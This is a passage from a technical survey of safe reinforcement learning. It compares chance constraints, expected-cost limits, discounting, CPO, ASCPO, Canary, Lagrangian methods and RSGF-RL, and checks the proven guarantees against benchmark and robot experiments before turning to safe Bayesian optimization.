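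Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, derive the matching formula for the probability that a whole run stays safe. It has the same form, but every action in a run gets the same weight, 1 if all the steps were safe and 0 otherwise. If a mistake at step 900 makes the run unsafe, the 899 good actions before it also get a weight of 0, and the weights don't show which action caused the failure.

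Small tolerances add to the noise. At a violation probability of 0.1%, a batch of 1,000 runs contains one failure on average, and 37% of batches contain none. A batch without failures provides no information about how to make failures rarer.

The same paper has a less noisy version, which replaces the outcome of the remaining steps with a learned estimate of the probability that they will all be safe. An action then has a useful weight as long as the run was safe up to that point, but an error in the estimate makes the gradient wrong too.

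### From unsafe steps to failed runs

Let U be the number of unsafe steps in a run. A run fails if U is at least 1, so

P(U ≥ 1) ≤ E[U].

If the expected number of unsafe steps, E[U], is at most ε, the probability of any violation is also at most ε. This is Boole's inequality again, because E[U] is the sum of the risks at each step. Unlike with the equal split used earlier, the policy can take more risk at the steps where it brings the most reward.

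An exact identity gives the price of this substitute:

E[U] = P(U ≥ 1) × (average number of unsafe steps in a failed run).

Suppose a robot that enters the forbidden zone typically stays there for 50 steps. Limiting E[U] to 1% then limits the violation probability to 0.02%, which is 50 times stricter than intended. If a single normally distributed error determines whether the robot enters the zone during the run, the margin grows from 2.33σ to 3.54σ.

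Raising the limit on E[U] to 0.5 corrects for this only as long as failures keep lasting 50 steps. A policy that cuts across a corner of the zone for one step in half of its runs also has E[U] = 0.5, but its violation probability is 50%. Training may well find this policy, since cutting the corner shortens the path.

Benchmark limits are far looser. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, ran tests on Safety Gym, a widely used set of simulated navigation tasks, with limits on expected cost of about 60 to 180 per episode. If each unsafe step costs one unit, a limit of 60 guarantees only that the violation probability is at most 60, which is true of any policy because a probability never exceeds 1. A policy that takes 60 unsafe steps in every run satisfies the limit. In an episode of 1,000 steps, so does a policy with a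 6% chance of being unsafe at every step and no unsafe steps otherwise.

Expected cost can still be a useful signal of how often a policy fails. In one of these tasks, Shen and colleagues found that the violation probability rose roughly in line with expected cost. An engineer who relies on such a trend has to measure it again for each task and training method.

The expected total cost can also be made exactly equal to the violation probability by assigning a cost of one to the first unsafe step in a run and zero to every other step. This requires adding one bit to the state to record whether the run has already failed. The conversion removes the excess caution but brings back the noise, because most runs of a fairly safe policy now have zero cost.

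### What discounting does to the bound

Reinforcement learning algorithms usually discount future rewards and costs, multiplying those at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. This makes learning more stable, but it also gives later failures less weight, so the inequality above no longer bounds the probability of failure by ε.

Mestres and colleagues work out the effect for a run with steps 0 to T. Write Uₜ = 1 if step t is unsafe and 0 otherwise. Their discounted constraint is

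E[Σ γᵗ Uₜ] ≤ (ε / (T + 1)) Σ γᵗ.

Every weight γᵗ is at least γᵀ, so dividing the discounted count by γᵀ gives a number no smaller than the true count. Therefore

P(U ≥ 1) ≤ E[U] ≤ γ⁻ᵀ E[Σ γᵗ Uₜ] ≤ εκ,

where κ is the average of 1, γ⁻¹, γ⁻² and so on up to γ⁻ᵀ. Without discounting, κ is 1 and the bound is ε. With discounting, κ grows almost exponentially with the horizon T. For ε = 5% and γ = 0.99, the results are:

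| Horizon T | Bound on the violation probability | Tolerance to enforce for a proven 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.5% | 3.8% |
| 100 | 8.6% | 2.9% |
| 200 | 16% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 116 (vacuous) | 0.002% |

The bound becomes vacuous at a horizon of about 450. This weakness comes from the constraint itself, not from a loose proof. At T = 1,000, the right side of the discounted constraint is 0.005, and a single unsafe step at step 528 or later adds less than that to the left side. A policy that crashes in every run therefore satisfies the constraint if the crash comes late and lasts one step.

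Mestres and colleagues fix this by dividing the tolerance by κ, as shown in the last column. At long horizons, this leaves almost no allowance for early risks. Choosing γ to suit the horizon is less restrictive. With γ = 0.999, the bound at horizon 1,000 is 8.6% again.

They also smooth the cost so that it rises as the robot approaches the edge of the safe set. The smoothed cost is never below the original, so the bound still holds. In their robot experiments, the probability constraint tended to stall learning, and they used the discounted, smoothed cost instead.

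### How much reward the cautious version gives up

Chen, Subramanian and Paternain bound the loss from limiting unsafe steps instead of failed runs. Let R be the best expected reward under the probability constraint, and R₀ the best reward when the expected number of unsafe steps is at most ε. Then

R₀ ≤ R ≤ R₀ + λεT/(T + 1).

Here λ is the Lagrange multiplier of the strict constraint, the rate at which the best reward rises as the policy is allowed to be unsafe a larger share of the time.

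The lower bound holds because the strict constraint is an inner approximation. The upper bound comes from comparing the strict constraint with an outer relaxation. The strict constraint allows an average share ε/(T + 1) of unsafe steps. Any policy that fails in at most an ε share of its runs is unsafe in at most an ε share of steps on average, so raising the allowance to ε admits every policy that meets the probability constraint. This increases the allowance by εT/(T + 1), and because the gains diminish as the allowance grows, each unit of increase adds at most λ to the optimal value.

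Suppose allowing one more percentage point of unsafe time would raise the reward by 2, so λ = 200. With ε = 5% and T = 100, the strict version gives up at most 9.9 units of reward. An engineer can compute this bound only after solving the strict problem, since λ depends on ε and the task. The proof assumes the network can represent any policy.

In experiments, neither constraint reliably produced the intended safety level. One task was to land a simulated spacecraft while keeping its speed below a limit throughout at least 95% of landings. Averaged over ten training runs, with 200 test landings each, the results were:

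| Training method | Landings within the speed limit |
|---|---|
| No constraint | 84.3% |
| Expected-cost constraint | 89.0% |
| Probability constraint, whole-run weights | 93.3% |
| Probability constraint, learned estimate | 95.3% |

Training with the expected-cost constraint did not produce a policy that met the strict limit on unsafe steps, since such a policy would have passed at least 95% of the time. The 95.3% is an average over ten policies, and it is too close to the target to show that each one reached it.

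The theory behind the probability method has the same gap. The algorithm raises a penalty on failures when fewer than 95% of runs are safe and lowers it otherwise. The safety theorem covers only the average over all policies produced during training. If training alternated between policies that are safe in 90% and 100% of their runs, the average would meet a 95% target even though half the policies missed it. The theorem also assumes that the algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy for each penalty, but the experiments took one gradient step at a time.

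#### Counting windows

Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, look for a compromise between the noisy gradient and the overcautious constraint. They count every window of w consecutive steps in a run that contains an unsafe step, and limit the expected count to ε. This is the constraint on unsafe steps when w = 1 and the probability constraint when the window spans the whole run. By Boole's inequality, every window length in between also keeps the violation probability at or below ε.

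However, intermediate lengths are not necessarily less cautious. With w = 6, a single unsafe step in the middle of a run makes six windows unsafe, so the constraint allows such a failure with probability at most ε/6, compared with ε when w = 1. A 50-step failure makes 55 windows unsafe, compared with 50 when w = 1.

The algorithm avoids this problem because it never enforces the limit on windows. It gives the policy a bonus at each step if the last six steps were all safe, and it adjusts the size of the bonus according to whether 95% of whole runs are safe. A 50-step failure then loses about nine times as many bonuses as a one-step failure, compared with 50 times under the plain step count. The bonus thus comes closer to counting failures, which may explain why it helped.

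The table gives the reward and the share of safe runs at the end of training on six simulated tasks, all with a 95% target.

| Task | Step count (w = 1) | Windows (w = 6) | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, run | 374, 60% | 380, 87% | 3, 61% |
| Ball, circle | 103, 63% | 143, 84% | 18, 81% |
| Ball, reach | 0.9, 66% | 1.5, 80% | −0.7, 76% |
| Car, run | 241, 56% | 230, 88% | 71, 87% |
| Car, circle | 55, 75% | 64, 82% | 27, 96% |
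| Car, reach | 1.2, 89% | 1.7, 88% | 0.0, 97% |

Windows beat the step count on both measures in four of the six tasks, but they never reached 95%. Only the whole-run constraint reached it, in two tasks where it earned little reward. The algorithm keeps increasing the bonus while safety is below the target, so the other runs had not settled on a solution when training stopped. Their safety levels apply only to those particular policies and are not guaranteed by the constraint.

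### Using the mean and variance of the cost

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, address a slightly different requirement, that a run's total cost C exceed a limit ℓ with probability at most ε. Their method, Canary, applies Cantelli's inequality to C. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of C, the constraint is

(1/ε − 1)σ² ≤ (ℓ − μ)², with μ ≤ ℓ.

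At ε = 2%, the mean cost has to lie at least seven standard deviations below the limit.

The mean is an ordinary expected cost, but the variance also requires the average of C², which is not a sum of costs at separate steps. Canary turns it into one. If yₜ is the cost accumulated before step t and cₜ the cost at that step, then, without discounting,

C² = Σ (cₜ² + 2yₜcₜ).

With yₜ in the state, a critic can estimate this sum like any other total cost. Canary then updates the policy as in constrained policy optimization, which limits how much each update can change the policy.

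Canary's main benefit is a less noisy estimate of the constraint. With N sampled runs and a violation probability p, the relative variance of a constraint that counts violations scales as 1/(pN). For CVaR the rate is 1/(εN), because only the worst ε share of runs matters, and for Canary it is 1/(fN), where f is the share of runs with any cost. Every run uses energy, so if energy use is the cost, f is 1 and a strict tolerance adds no noise. The advantage largely disappears when the cost is a collision, because most runs have none. Canary therefore helps least with the requirement that a robot never enter a forbidden zone.

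Tangri and Calliess compared these constraints at ε = 2%, training 30 policies per method on each task. Each cell gives the average violation probability, the number of policies within the tolerance, and the average reward.

| Task | Canary | CVaR | Counting violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking on a limited battery | 0.2%, 30 of 30, 81 | 3.8%, 0 of 30, 123 | 3.0%, 0 of 30, 203 |
| Navigating around hazards | 1.1%, 26 of 30, 4.0 | 1.5%, 26 of 30, 6.4 | 6.0%, 0 of 30, 12.1 |
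| Crossing an icy grid | 1.6%, 26 of 30, 0.67 | 2.0%, 16 of 30, 0.93 | 4.1%, 2 of 30, 0.96 |

Canary was the safest of the three in every task but earned the least reward. The CVaR guarantee can fail when an algorithm has to estimate CVaR from samples. On the walking task, for example, none of the 30 CVaR policies met the tolerance.

Canary's own safety record is due partly to cost distributions that were milder than the worst case allowed by Cantelli's inequality. On the walking and navigation tasks, all 60 policies violated the Cantelli constraint at the end of training. The constraint requires the mean cost to be seven standard deviations below the limit, but it was typically 6.1 below for walking and 5.0 for navigation. With those margins, the inequality limits the violation probabilities to at most 2.6% and 3.8%, both above the tolerance. The measured rates were lower than these bounds.

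They were still far from normal. Tangri and Calliess calculate that a normal distribution with the same mean and variance would give a violation probability for walking of around one in a billion, about two million times too low.

### Policies that toss a coin

Shen and colleagues prove that, under mild continuity conditions, an optimal policy under a chance constraint needs at most two candidate actions in each state and a biased coin to choose between them.

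Each action can be plotted as a point in the plane, with its expected future reward on one axis and its probability of staying safe on the other. Choosing at random among actions gives a weighted average of their points. The best average that meets the safety requirement lies on the boundary of the region these averages fill, and mixing at most two actions is enough to reach any point on that boundary.

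Suppose a shortcut earns a reward of 10 and fails 20% of the time, while a detour earns 1 and never fails. If the failure probability may not exceed ε = 5%, a deterministic policy has to take the detour. A policy that randomly takes the shortcut a quarter of the time fails exactly 5% of the time and earns an average reward of 3.25. But this guarantee holds only before the route is chosen, and anyone on board when the robot takes the shortcut faces a 20% risk of failure.

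In a simulated task with dangerous regions between the start and the goal, using the coin raised the average reward from 0.87 to 1.83 at the same 17% probability of violation. The advantage disappeared at about 22%, where a policy without randomness could cross the gap between the regions every time.

The constraint requires that, from any safe state, the probability of becoming unsafe within the next T steps is at most ε. This risk accumulates over longer missions. At ε = 5%, a mission of 10T steps can have up to a 40% chance of failing.

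To train such policies, Shen and colleagues replace the chance constraint with a discounted expected cost. They prove that this is an inner approximation if γ is large enough and T small enough, but they do not say how to find suitable values. The discounting argument above gives an explicit rule. Each unsafe step within the horizon adds at least γᵀ to the discounted count, so limiting the expected count to εγᵀ keeps the violation probability at or below ε. For ε = 5%, γ = 0.99 and T = 100, the limit is about 0.018.

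The Safety Gym tests used the much larger cost limits mentioned earlier. Shen and colleagues trained several policies with different limits, then chose two of them and a fixed probability for mixing them. Mixing raised the reward at a given expected cost in the ranges where the theory predicts a gain.

The calculation behind this mixture assumes that the robot tosses the coin once and follows the chosen policy for the whole run. In the published procedure, the robot tosses it again at every step, which can produce different behaviour. If one policy passes an obstacle on the left and the other on the right, switching between them at random can take the robot into it. Tossing the coin once per run gives the calculated safety level.

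### What can be computed in reasonable time

Some constraints on sequential decisions are hard to satisfy even when the engineer knows every transition probability. In *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan (2025) determines how closely an algorithm can meet them in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem size.

A limit on expected total cost is easy to handle because linear programming finds the best policy exactly, provided the policy may use randomness. In a small known model, a limit on the probability of entering a forbidden zone is equally easy, because the extra bit described earlier turns that probability into an expected cost.

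The problem becomes difficult when the limit applies to an amount that builds up during a run. In McMahan's example, a self-driving vehicle must never run out of fuel and must keep its wear below a limit with high probability. Finding any policy that meets such limits is NP-hard in general, with or without randomness. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) had already proved a similar hardness result for accumulated costs that must stay within a budget at all times, so it accepts policies that meet the budget approximately.

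McMahan's algorithm accepts a small slack η in the constraints. The policy it returns earns at least as much as the best policy that meets the original limits, and it satisfies the following:

| Required | Achieved in polynomial time |
|---|---|
| Expected total cost at most B | Expected total cost at most B + η |
| Total cost never above B | Total cost never above B + η |
| Total cost above B with probability at most ε | Total cost above B + η with probability at most ε + η |

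The method gives each state a budget. For a chance constraint, this is the risk that the policy may still take. When the policy acts, it divides the budget among the possible next states. With a budget of 3% and two equally likely next states, it could assign them 1% and 5%. Finding the best division is as hard as the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. The algorithm therefore rounds budgets and costs to a grid, and this rounding causes the slack.

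The result is an outer relaxation with a known error, so tightening the limits restores the guarantee. When the limits are set to B − η and ε − η, the solver either returns a policy that fully satisfies the original chance constraint or reports that no policy satisfies the tightened one. In the second case, a policy that only just meets the original limits may still exist.

For a single limit on expected cost, McMahan's bound on the running time grows like 1/η³ as the slack η shrinks. With a chance constraint, the state must also record the accumulated cost, which raises the growth to about 1/η⁹, so halving the slack can multiply the running time by about 500. A tolerance of 10⁻⁵ requires an even smaller slack, and at that scale running in polynomial time doesn't make the algorithm practical.

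The exponent also rises with the number of constraints. If that number grows as a fixed root of the problem size, finding a policy within any given slack is NP-hard. McMahan extends the method to continuous states, such as a robot's position and speed, when rewards, costs and transitions change gradually from state to state. The extension covers limits on expected cost and limits that must always hold, but not chance constraints.

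## From theorem to code in constrained policy optimization

Canary builds on constrained policy optimization (CPO), one of the best-known methods for training a neural network under a limit on expected cost. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) proved that a certain update keeps the cost within the limit throughout training. The steps it allows are too small to be practical, so their program runs a different update. They explain each replacement, so readers can trace the guarantee from the proof to the code.

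### The update with a proof

Nobody knows the cost of a new policy until the robot has tried it. CPO therefore predicts the cost from runs of the old policy, using cost advantages. The cost advantage A(s, a) is the amount by which action a in state s raises the expected future cost, compared with the old policy's average in that state. If J(π) is the expected total discounted cost of the old policy π, the prediction for a new policy π′ is

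J(π) + E[A(s, a)] / (1 − γ),

where the states come from the old policy's runs and the actions from the new policy.

The prediction can be wrong because the new policy also visits different states. Suppose the old policy takes a side passage in 10% of runs and crosses the forbidden zone in 10% of those runs. Its expected cost is 0.01 crossings per run. A new policy doubles both probabilities, so its true expected cost is 0.04. Without discounting, the prediction is 0.03, because it includes the extra visits at the old crossing rate and the higher crossing rate at the old number of visits, but omits their combined effect. With a limit of 0.03, CPO would accept a policy that exceeds the limit by a third.

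Achiam and colleagues bound this error:

J(π′) ≤ J(π) + E[A(s, a)] / (1 − γ) + √2 γ A* √D / (1 − γ)².

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies' action probabilities, averaged over the states the old policy visits. A* is the size of the new policy's largest expected cost advantage in any state. The effective length of a run, 1/(1 − γ), appears twice because a changed action can lead the robot into new states for the rest of the run, and each of those states can add cost.

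The update with a proof keeps the whole right side at or below the limit d. This condition is an inner approximation of the expected-cost constraint, so if training starts with a safe policy, every later policy is also safe. A similar penalty in the objective ensures that the expected reward never falls.

With γ = 0.99 and A* = 1, √D is multiplied by about 14,000. If the old policy is five units below its limit and the predicted cost stays the same, D can be at most 0.00000013. A typical implementation allows 0.01, about 78,000 times as much. A policy at its limit can move only in directions that lower the predicted cost.

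Even this update is idealized. A* is a maximum over all states, including states the robot has never visited, so it cannot be determined from samples. The proof also treats the averages as exact.

### From the proof to the program

CPO's first change is to drop the penalty and require only that D stay within a fixed radius ρ, called a trust region. The predicted cost must still be at most d, but the true cost can now exceed d by up to

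√(2ρ) γ A* / (1 − γ)².

With ρ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and A* = 1, the allowed excess is about 1,400. If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost of any policy is at most 1/(1 − γ), or 100, so the bound is vacuous. These settings are ordinary. Mestres and colleagues used the same radius and discount factor when they ran CPO in 2026, and an A* of 1 is modest, since a single action can raise the expected future cost by nearly 100.

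Subtracting the excess from the limit in advance would restore the guarantee in principle, but here it would make the limit negative, which no policy could meet. Shrinking the trust region would also reduce the excess, but it would make each policy update smaller. If A* stayed at 1, reducing the excess to one unit would require a radius of about five billionths. A* usually shrinks as the two policies get closer, and if it shrank in proportion to √ρ, a radius of seven millionths would be enough. But the trust region limits only the average difference between the policies, so the new policy can still behave very differently in a rarely visited state and keep A* large.

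Shortening the horizon helps more. With the same radius and A* = 1, the excess falls below the largest possible total cost when γ is below 0.88, an effective run length of less than about eight steps.

The excess that the violation bound allows does not accumulate across updates, because each update starts from the current policy's own cost.

The trust-region problem is still too hard to solve for a network with thousands of weights. The program therefore replaces the predicted cost with a linear function of the weights and D with a quadratic one, which are both close to the originals near the current weights. This gives a small convex problem, but its solution may violate either of the original conditions. If it does, the bound of d plus the excess no longer applies.

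A line search partly repairs this. The program shortens the step until the predicted cost and D, computed without the linear and quadratic approximations, both meet their limits. The proof of the violation bound uses only these two conditions and does not need the update to be optimal. The line search would therefore restore the bound if the program could compute the averages exactly.

The program has to estimate expected costs from a batch of runs. Suppose a batch has 30 runs and the cost per run has a standard deviation of 30. The average cost then has a standard error of about 5.5, and a policy with a true expected cost of 31 appears to meet a limit of 25 about one time in seven. Neither the theorem nor the program includes a β for this error. The line search uses the same batch that produced the step, so it cannot catch a mistake caused by unusually low costs in that batch.

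Sometimes these errors take the policy so far past the limit that no step in the trust region can bring it back. The program then takes a step to lower the cost, ignoring the reward. No theorem limits how many such recovery steps it needs, and the policy stays over the limit in the meantime.

Achiam and colleagues recommend adding a safety factor because of these approximations. They increase the cost of each step by a learned estimate of the probability that the robot will soon enter an unsafe state. The estimate is never negative, so a policy that meets the limit on the increased cost also meets the original limit, even if the estimate is poor. Whether the margin is wide enough to cover the other errors has to be tested, and in their experiments it covered almost all of them.

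### Tuning a coefficient that the theorem fixes

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, wanted a stronger guarantee than a limit on expected total cost. Their method, ASCPO, is meant to keep the largest cost at any single step of a run below a limit w with high probability. If this largest cost has mean μ and variance V, the constraint is

μ + kV ≤ w,

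where the engineer chooses k. By Cantelli's inequality, the violation probability is then at most 1/(1 + k²V).

This bound depends on the variance, so choosing k doesn't determine the violation probability. With k = 10, the bound is about 1% when the standard deviation is 1, but 50% when it is 0.1, because the constraint then leaves only one standard deviation between the mean and the limit. Zhao and colleagues state their guarantee in terms of the smallest variance that any policy can have, which they assume is positive but do not know. Canary avoids the problem by measuring its margin in standard deviations.

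The main theorem covers an update that keeps an upper bound on μ + kV below w. Zhao and colleagues build this bound by working out how much the mean and variance can change between two policies in the worst case over all states.

The published proof contains an error. It starts with discounted costs, where one term has (1 − γ)² in the denominator, and then lets γ approach 1. For runs longer than one step, this term grows without limit, but the proof replaces it with a multiple of H(1 − H), where H is the number of steps. The replacement is negative, so it lowers the bound as the new policy moves away from the old one. The proof may be fixable, because the total cost of a finite run stays finite, but the theorem does not follow from the argument given.

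The program departs from the theorem. One coefficient, a norm of the distribution of starting states, equals 1 in theory, but Zhao and colleagues tune it as a positive number because this improved performance. Any value below 1 can make the computed bound smaller than the theorem requires. They also tune a second quantity, which in the theorem is computed from the policies, because its estimates were unstable. Elsewhere they replace the maximum over states with an average, which gave better and more stable convergence. As in CPO, they use a trust region instead of the distance penalty in the objective.

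After these changes, k sets the level of caution, but no formula connects it to a violation probability. Similarly, in safe Bayesian optimization, engineers often tune a constant instead of deriving it from the theory.

Zhao and colleagues tested ASCPO on 19 simulated tasks with seven kinds of robot and generally found lower costs than with CPO, Lagrangian methods and several others. They set the cost limit to zero for every method, and since costs cannot be negative, μ + kV ≤ 0 holds only if every run has zero cost. The near-zero average costs they report therefore violate the constraint, whatever the value of k. The experiments show how close each method can get to zero, but they do not test whether ASCPO achieves a chosen probability.

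### Lagrangian methods

Lagrangian methods replace the constraint with a penalty. The policy learns to maximize reward minus λ times cost, and the program raises λ while the cost is above the limit and lowers it otherwise. These methods are easy to add to most training algorithms. Their guarantees, where they exist, cover either the policy at convergence or, like the one in the previous section, only an average over training.

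In practice, the cost often oscillates around the limit because λ reacts with a delay. Suppose the limit is 25 and each update changes λ by 0.01 times the difference between the cost and the limit. If the cost stays at 60 for 50 updates, λ rises by 17.5. If the policy then becomes very cautious and its cost drops to 5, λ needs about 88 updates to return to its starting value. During that time the robot gives up reward that the limit would have allowed. If λ then falls too low, the cost rises above the limit again.

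In Achiam and colleagues' comparison, a simulated four-legged robot trained with a Lagrangian method roughly met its cost limit until about the 350th update, when it learned to run. Its cost then rose sharply before λ could adjust. Starting λ at 1,000 kept a simpler robot within its limit but substantially reduced its reward.

CPO has no such delay because it computes the multiplier from scratch at every update. The engineer also doesn't have to choose a fixed penalty weight, which can be difficult. On the same four-legged robot, a weight of 1 led to very high constraint costs, while a weight of 5 produced a policy that never learned to earn any reward.

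### What the benchmarks found

In the 2017 experiments, CPO stayed close to its limits and the Lagrangian method often missed them. A comparison at OpenAI two years later reversed the ranking. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced Safety Gym and trained policies on 18 of its tasks, with three training runs per task. The limit was an average of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. For the two simpler robots, each update used 30 episodes.

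All values in the table are for the final policies and are relative to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm, run without any constraint. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) is the unconstrained method that CPO extends. Excess cost is the average amount by which the cost exceeded the limit, counting policies below the limit as zero.

| Method | Reward | Excess cost |
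|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| PPO with a Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| TRPO with a Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 |

CPO removed only about 40% of the excess, while the Lagrangian methods removed nearly all of it but lost much of the reward. On the four-legged robot tasks, CPO's excess was slightly higher than unconstrained PPO's. The Lagrangian methods stayed near the limit on those tasks but earned almost no reward.

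Ray and colleagues attributed CPO's result to its approximation errors and noted that the result contradicted the 2017 paper. They also suggested that the new tasks were harder than the old ones. But they had left out the learned safety factor, which had compensated for most of those errors in the earlier experiments. The comparison is therefore unfair to CPO as its inventors recommended using it, but it does show how little protection the remaining steps provide on their own.

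More recent tests also give mixed results. Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025), in *SafeOR-Gym*, built test problems from industrial planning, such as scheduling power plants, managing inventory and blending chemicals. They compared eight algorithms on eight problems with a cost limit of 25. TRPO with a Lagrangian met the limit in five problems and CPO in four. The other six algorithms met it in one to three.

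These problems are hard for such methods because many of the decisions are discrete. A small change in the policy's output can assign a batch to a different machine and make the whole schedule infeasible. A linear prediction of the cost, like CPO's, is then unreliable even for a small step. Ramanujam and colleagues also describe noisy Lagrangian multipliers and training that oscillates. Delays add to the difficulty, since a decision may not cause a violation until several periods later.

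In several problems, the final policy's cost in evaluation differed from its cost at the end of training by more than 100 units and more than 30%. This happened most often with P3O, an algorithm that adds a penalty to PPO. Checking the cost during training would not have revealed how these policies behaved afterward.

Seven of the eight problems have no randomness, and for these a standard optimization solver can find the best plan while enforcing every constraint. Ramanujam and colleagues used these solutions as a reference for the best achievable reward. Someone who has such a model and enough compute to run the solver can get a feasible plan without a learned policy.

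### Humanoids and drones

Mestres and colleagues applied a newer method, robust safe gradient flow (RSGF-RL), to a humanoid and a small drone. Its theory accounts for sampling error and bias, two of the errors that CPO's violation bound leaves out.

Let V(θ) be the expected cost minus its limit when the network has weights θ, so V is at most zero for a policy that meets the limit. The method looks for the direction ξ closest to the one that improves reward fastest, subject to

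aV + ∇V·ξ + (c/2)|ξ|² ≤ 0,

and then changes the weights by hξ. The positive constants a and c are settings, and h is the step size.

The quadratic term covers the error of the linear prediction, much as the distance penalty does in CPO's proof. If the gradient of V changes at a rate of at most L, the new value of V is at most

V + h∇V·ξ + (L/2)h²|ξ|².

Together with the constraint, this implies that the new value is at most (1 − ah)V, provided h is no larger than either c/L or 1/a. A safe policy therefore stays safe, and an unsafe policy's violation shrinks at every update.

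This argument needs exact values of V and its gradient, but Mestres and colleagues extend it to estimates. With high probability, the violation stays below a bound that depends on the estimates' bias and sampling error. The probability that the bound fails at a single update is multiplied by the number of updates, so a long training run needs more data per update for the same confidence.

In simulation, they trained the humanoid to walk, squat and crawl, and the drone to fly between targets while avoiding obstacles. RSGF-RL produced fewer violations than unconstrained PPO in the humanoid tasks, and fewer than PPO with safety penalties in the drone task, with comparable rewards in walking and flying. For squatting, RSGF-RL was safer than CPO and PPO with a Lagrangian. The trained policies then ran on the physical robots without further training. The drone avoided approaching obstacles and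 stayed inside its arena.

Mestres and colleagues devote a section to the theorem assumptions that their experiments do not meet. They used fewer runs per update than the theory requires and did not satisfy its condition on the step size. They also have no tight bounds on the bias of their estimates. In the crawling task, they lowered the height limit from 30 cm to 20 cm during training, so the theorem applies only to periods when the limit was constant.

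The published settings allow a rough estimate of the gap between the theorem and the experiment. The squatting policy has about 164,000 weights between its hidden layers alone, and training took about 6,000 updates. If each component of the estimated gradient is at most 1 in size, the allowed sampling error is at most 0.1, and β is 5% for the whole training run, the theorem requires about 800 million independent runs per update. The experiment used 4,096 segments of 24 steps each.

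Those short segments also introduce bias. At 50 steps per second, 24 steps last about half a second, and the program ignores any cost after a segment ends. If the robot loses its balance near the end of one segment and breaks the height limit in the next, the program doesn't attribute the violation to the actions that caused it.

The theorem also guarantees only slow recovery from an unsafe start. In the humanoid tasks, ah is 0.00001, so 6,000 updates shrink the guaranteed bound on an initial violation by only about 6%. The theorem therefore does not explain the large improvement in the experiments.

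Exact enforcement would not have usefully bounded the probability of failure either, because the experiments limit a discounted expected cost with γ = 0.99. The humanoid's episodes last 500 steps with a tolerance of 10%, so the discounting argument in the previous section gives a bound of about 3 on the violation probability, which is vacuous because no probability exceeds 1. The drone's settings match that section's 1,000-step case, where the bound is also vacuous. The only evidence that these robots are safe therefore comes from the test runs.

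### Promises, proofs and programs

A reader who sees only the abstracts could easily miss these differences. The table lists each of the three methods' main claim, proof and code.

| Method | Claim | What the proof covers | What the program enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration" | Expected cost at most d plus an excess, which can be vacuous | Predicted cost within the limit on the current batch, when a recovery step is not needed |
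| ASCPO | High-probability safety at every step | An update with exact worst-case terms, subject to the error described above | A similar constraint with tuned coefficients and averages |
| RSGF-RL | With high probability, violations limited by estimation bias and sampling error | The same claim, given enough runs and small enough steps | The same kind of update with fewer runs, larger steps and unknown bias |

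The wording can also change within a paper. The CPO abstract includes the qualifier "near", but when discussing earlier work, Achiam and colleagues write that their method "guarantees constraint satisfaction throughout training". That is true of the update with the distance penalty, but the program never runs that update. Mestres and colleagues later listed CPO among methods that generally do not guarantee safety during learning.

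The three papers are open about this. Achiam and colleagues describe their algorithm as an approximation and explain why it needs a safety factor. Zhao and colleagues list the coefficients they tune, and the abstract of the RSGF-RL paper mentions the bias. Readers can reconstruct most of how the guarantee changed from the implementation sections, but none of the papers calculates its bound at the settings used in the experiments.

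The theory also explains why a cost prediction becomes unreliable as the policy moves away from its data, and so why it makes sense to limit the size of each step. It led Mestres and colleagues to a correction that takes little computation and acts only when the ordinary PPO step would break the estimated constraint. Measured violations usually fall when engineers use these methods, even where the proven bound is vacuous.

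It is harder to say how much of that improvement depends on the theory. On the squatting task, ordinary PPO with a well-chosen safety penalty was about as safe as RSGF-RL and earned a similar reward. But the right penalty was hard to find and varied from task to task. On the drone, larger penalties made PPO training unstable, while RSGF-RL needed little tuning. In these experiments, the main practical advantage of RSGF-RL was that the engineer didn't have to search for the right penalty.

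## Tuned constants in place of derived margins: safe Bayesian optimization

Zhao and colleagues tuned coefficients in ASCPO while making several other approximations, so we can't tell from their experiments how much the tuning alone weakened the guarantee. The effect of tuning is easier to isolate in safe Bayesian optimization, where the safety proof depends on one number. Engineers usually replace that number with a constant, and researchers have measured how often the replacement fails.

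Bayesian optimization tunes a machine by trying one setting at a time and using a statistical model of the results to choose the next. It suits problems where only a few trials are practical, such as tuning the controller of a motor or a drone. In the safe version, every trial must stay within a safety limit, not just the final setting. The best-known algorithm is SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015.

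### How SafeOpt chooses a setting

Suppose an engineer wants to find the best speed for the robot that drives along the forbidden zone. The setting x is the speed, and the safety function g(x) is the robot's smallest distance from the zone during a test drive at that speed. A speed is safe if g(x) is at least a threshold h, here zero. The engineer doesn't know g, and each test drive gives only a noisy measurement of it at the speed tested.

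SafeOpt models g with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of settings are jointly normal. A kernel function sets how strongly the values at two settings are correlated. The correlation usually decreases as the settings get farther apart, at a rate set by the kernel's length scale. After each trial, the model gives every setting a predicted value μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which is small near the settings already tried and larger elsewhere.

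The lower confidence limit is the predicted value minus a multiple of the standard deviation. This multiple is the width factor. SafeOpt then works as follows:

1. Start with at least one setting that is known to be safe.
2. Update the model and find the settings whose lower confidence limit is above the threshold.
3. Among these, keep the settings that could be the best and those whose trial could show that further settings are safe.
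4. Try the one with the widest confidence interval and return to step 2.

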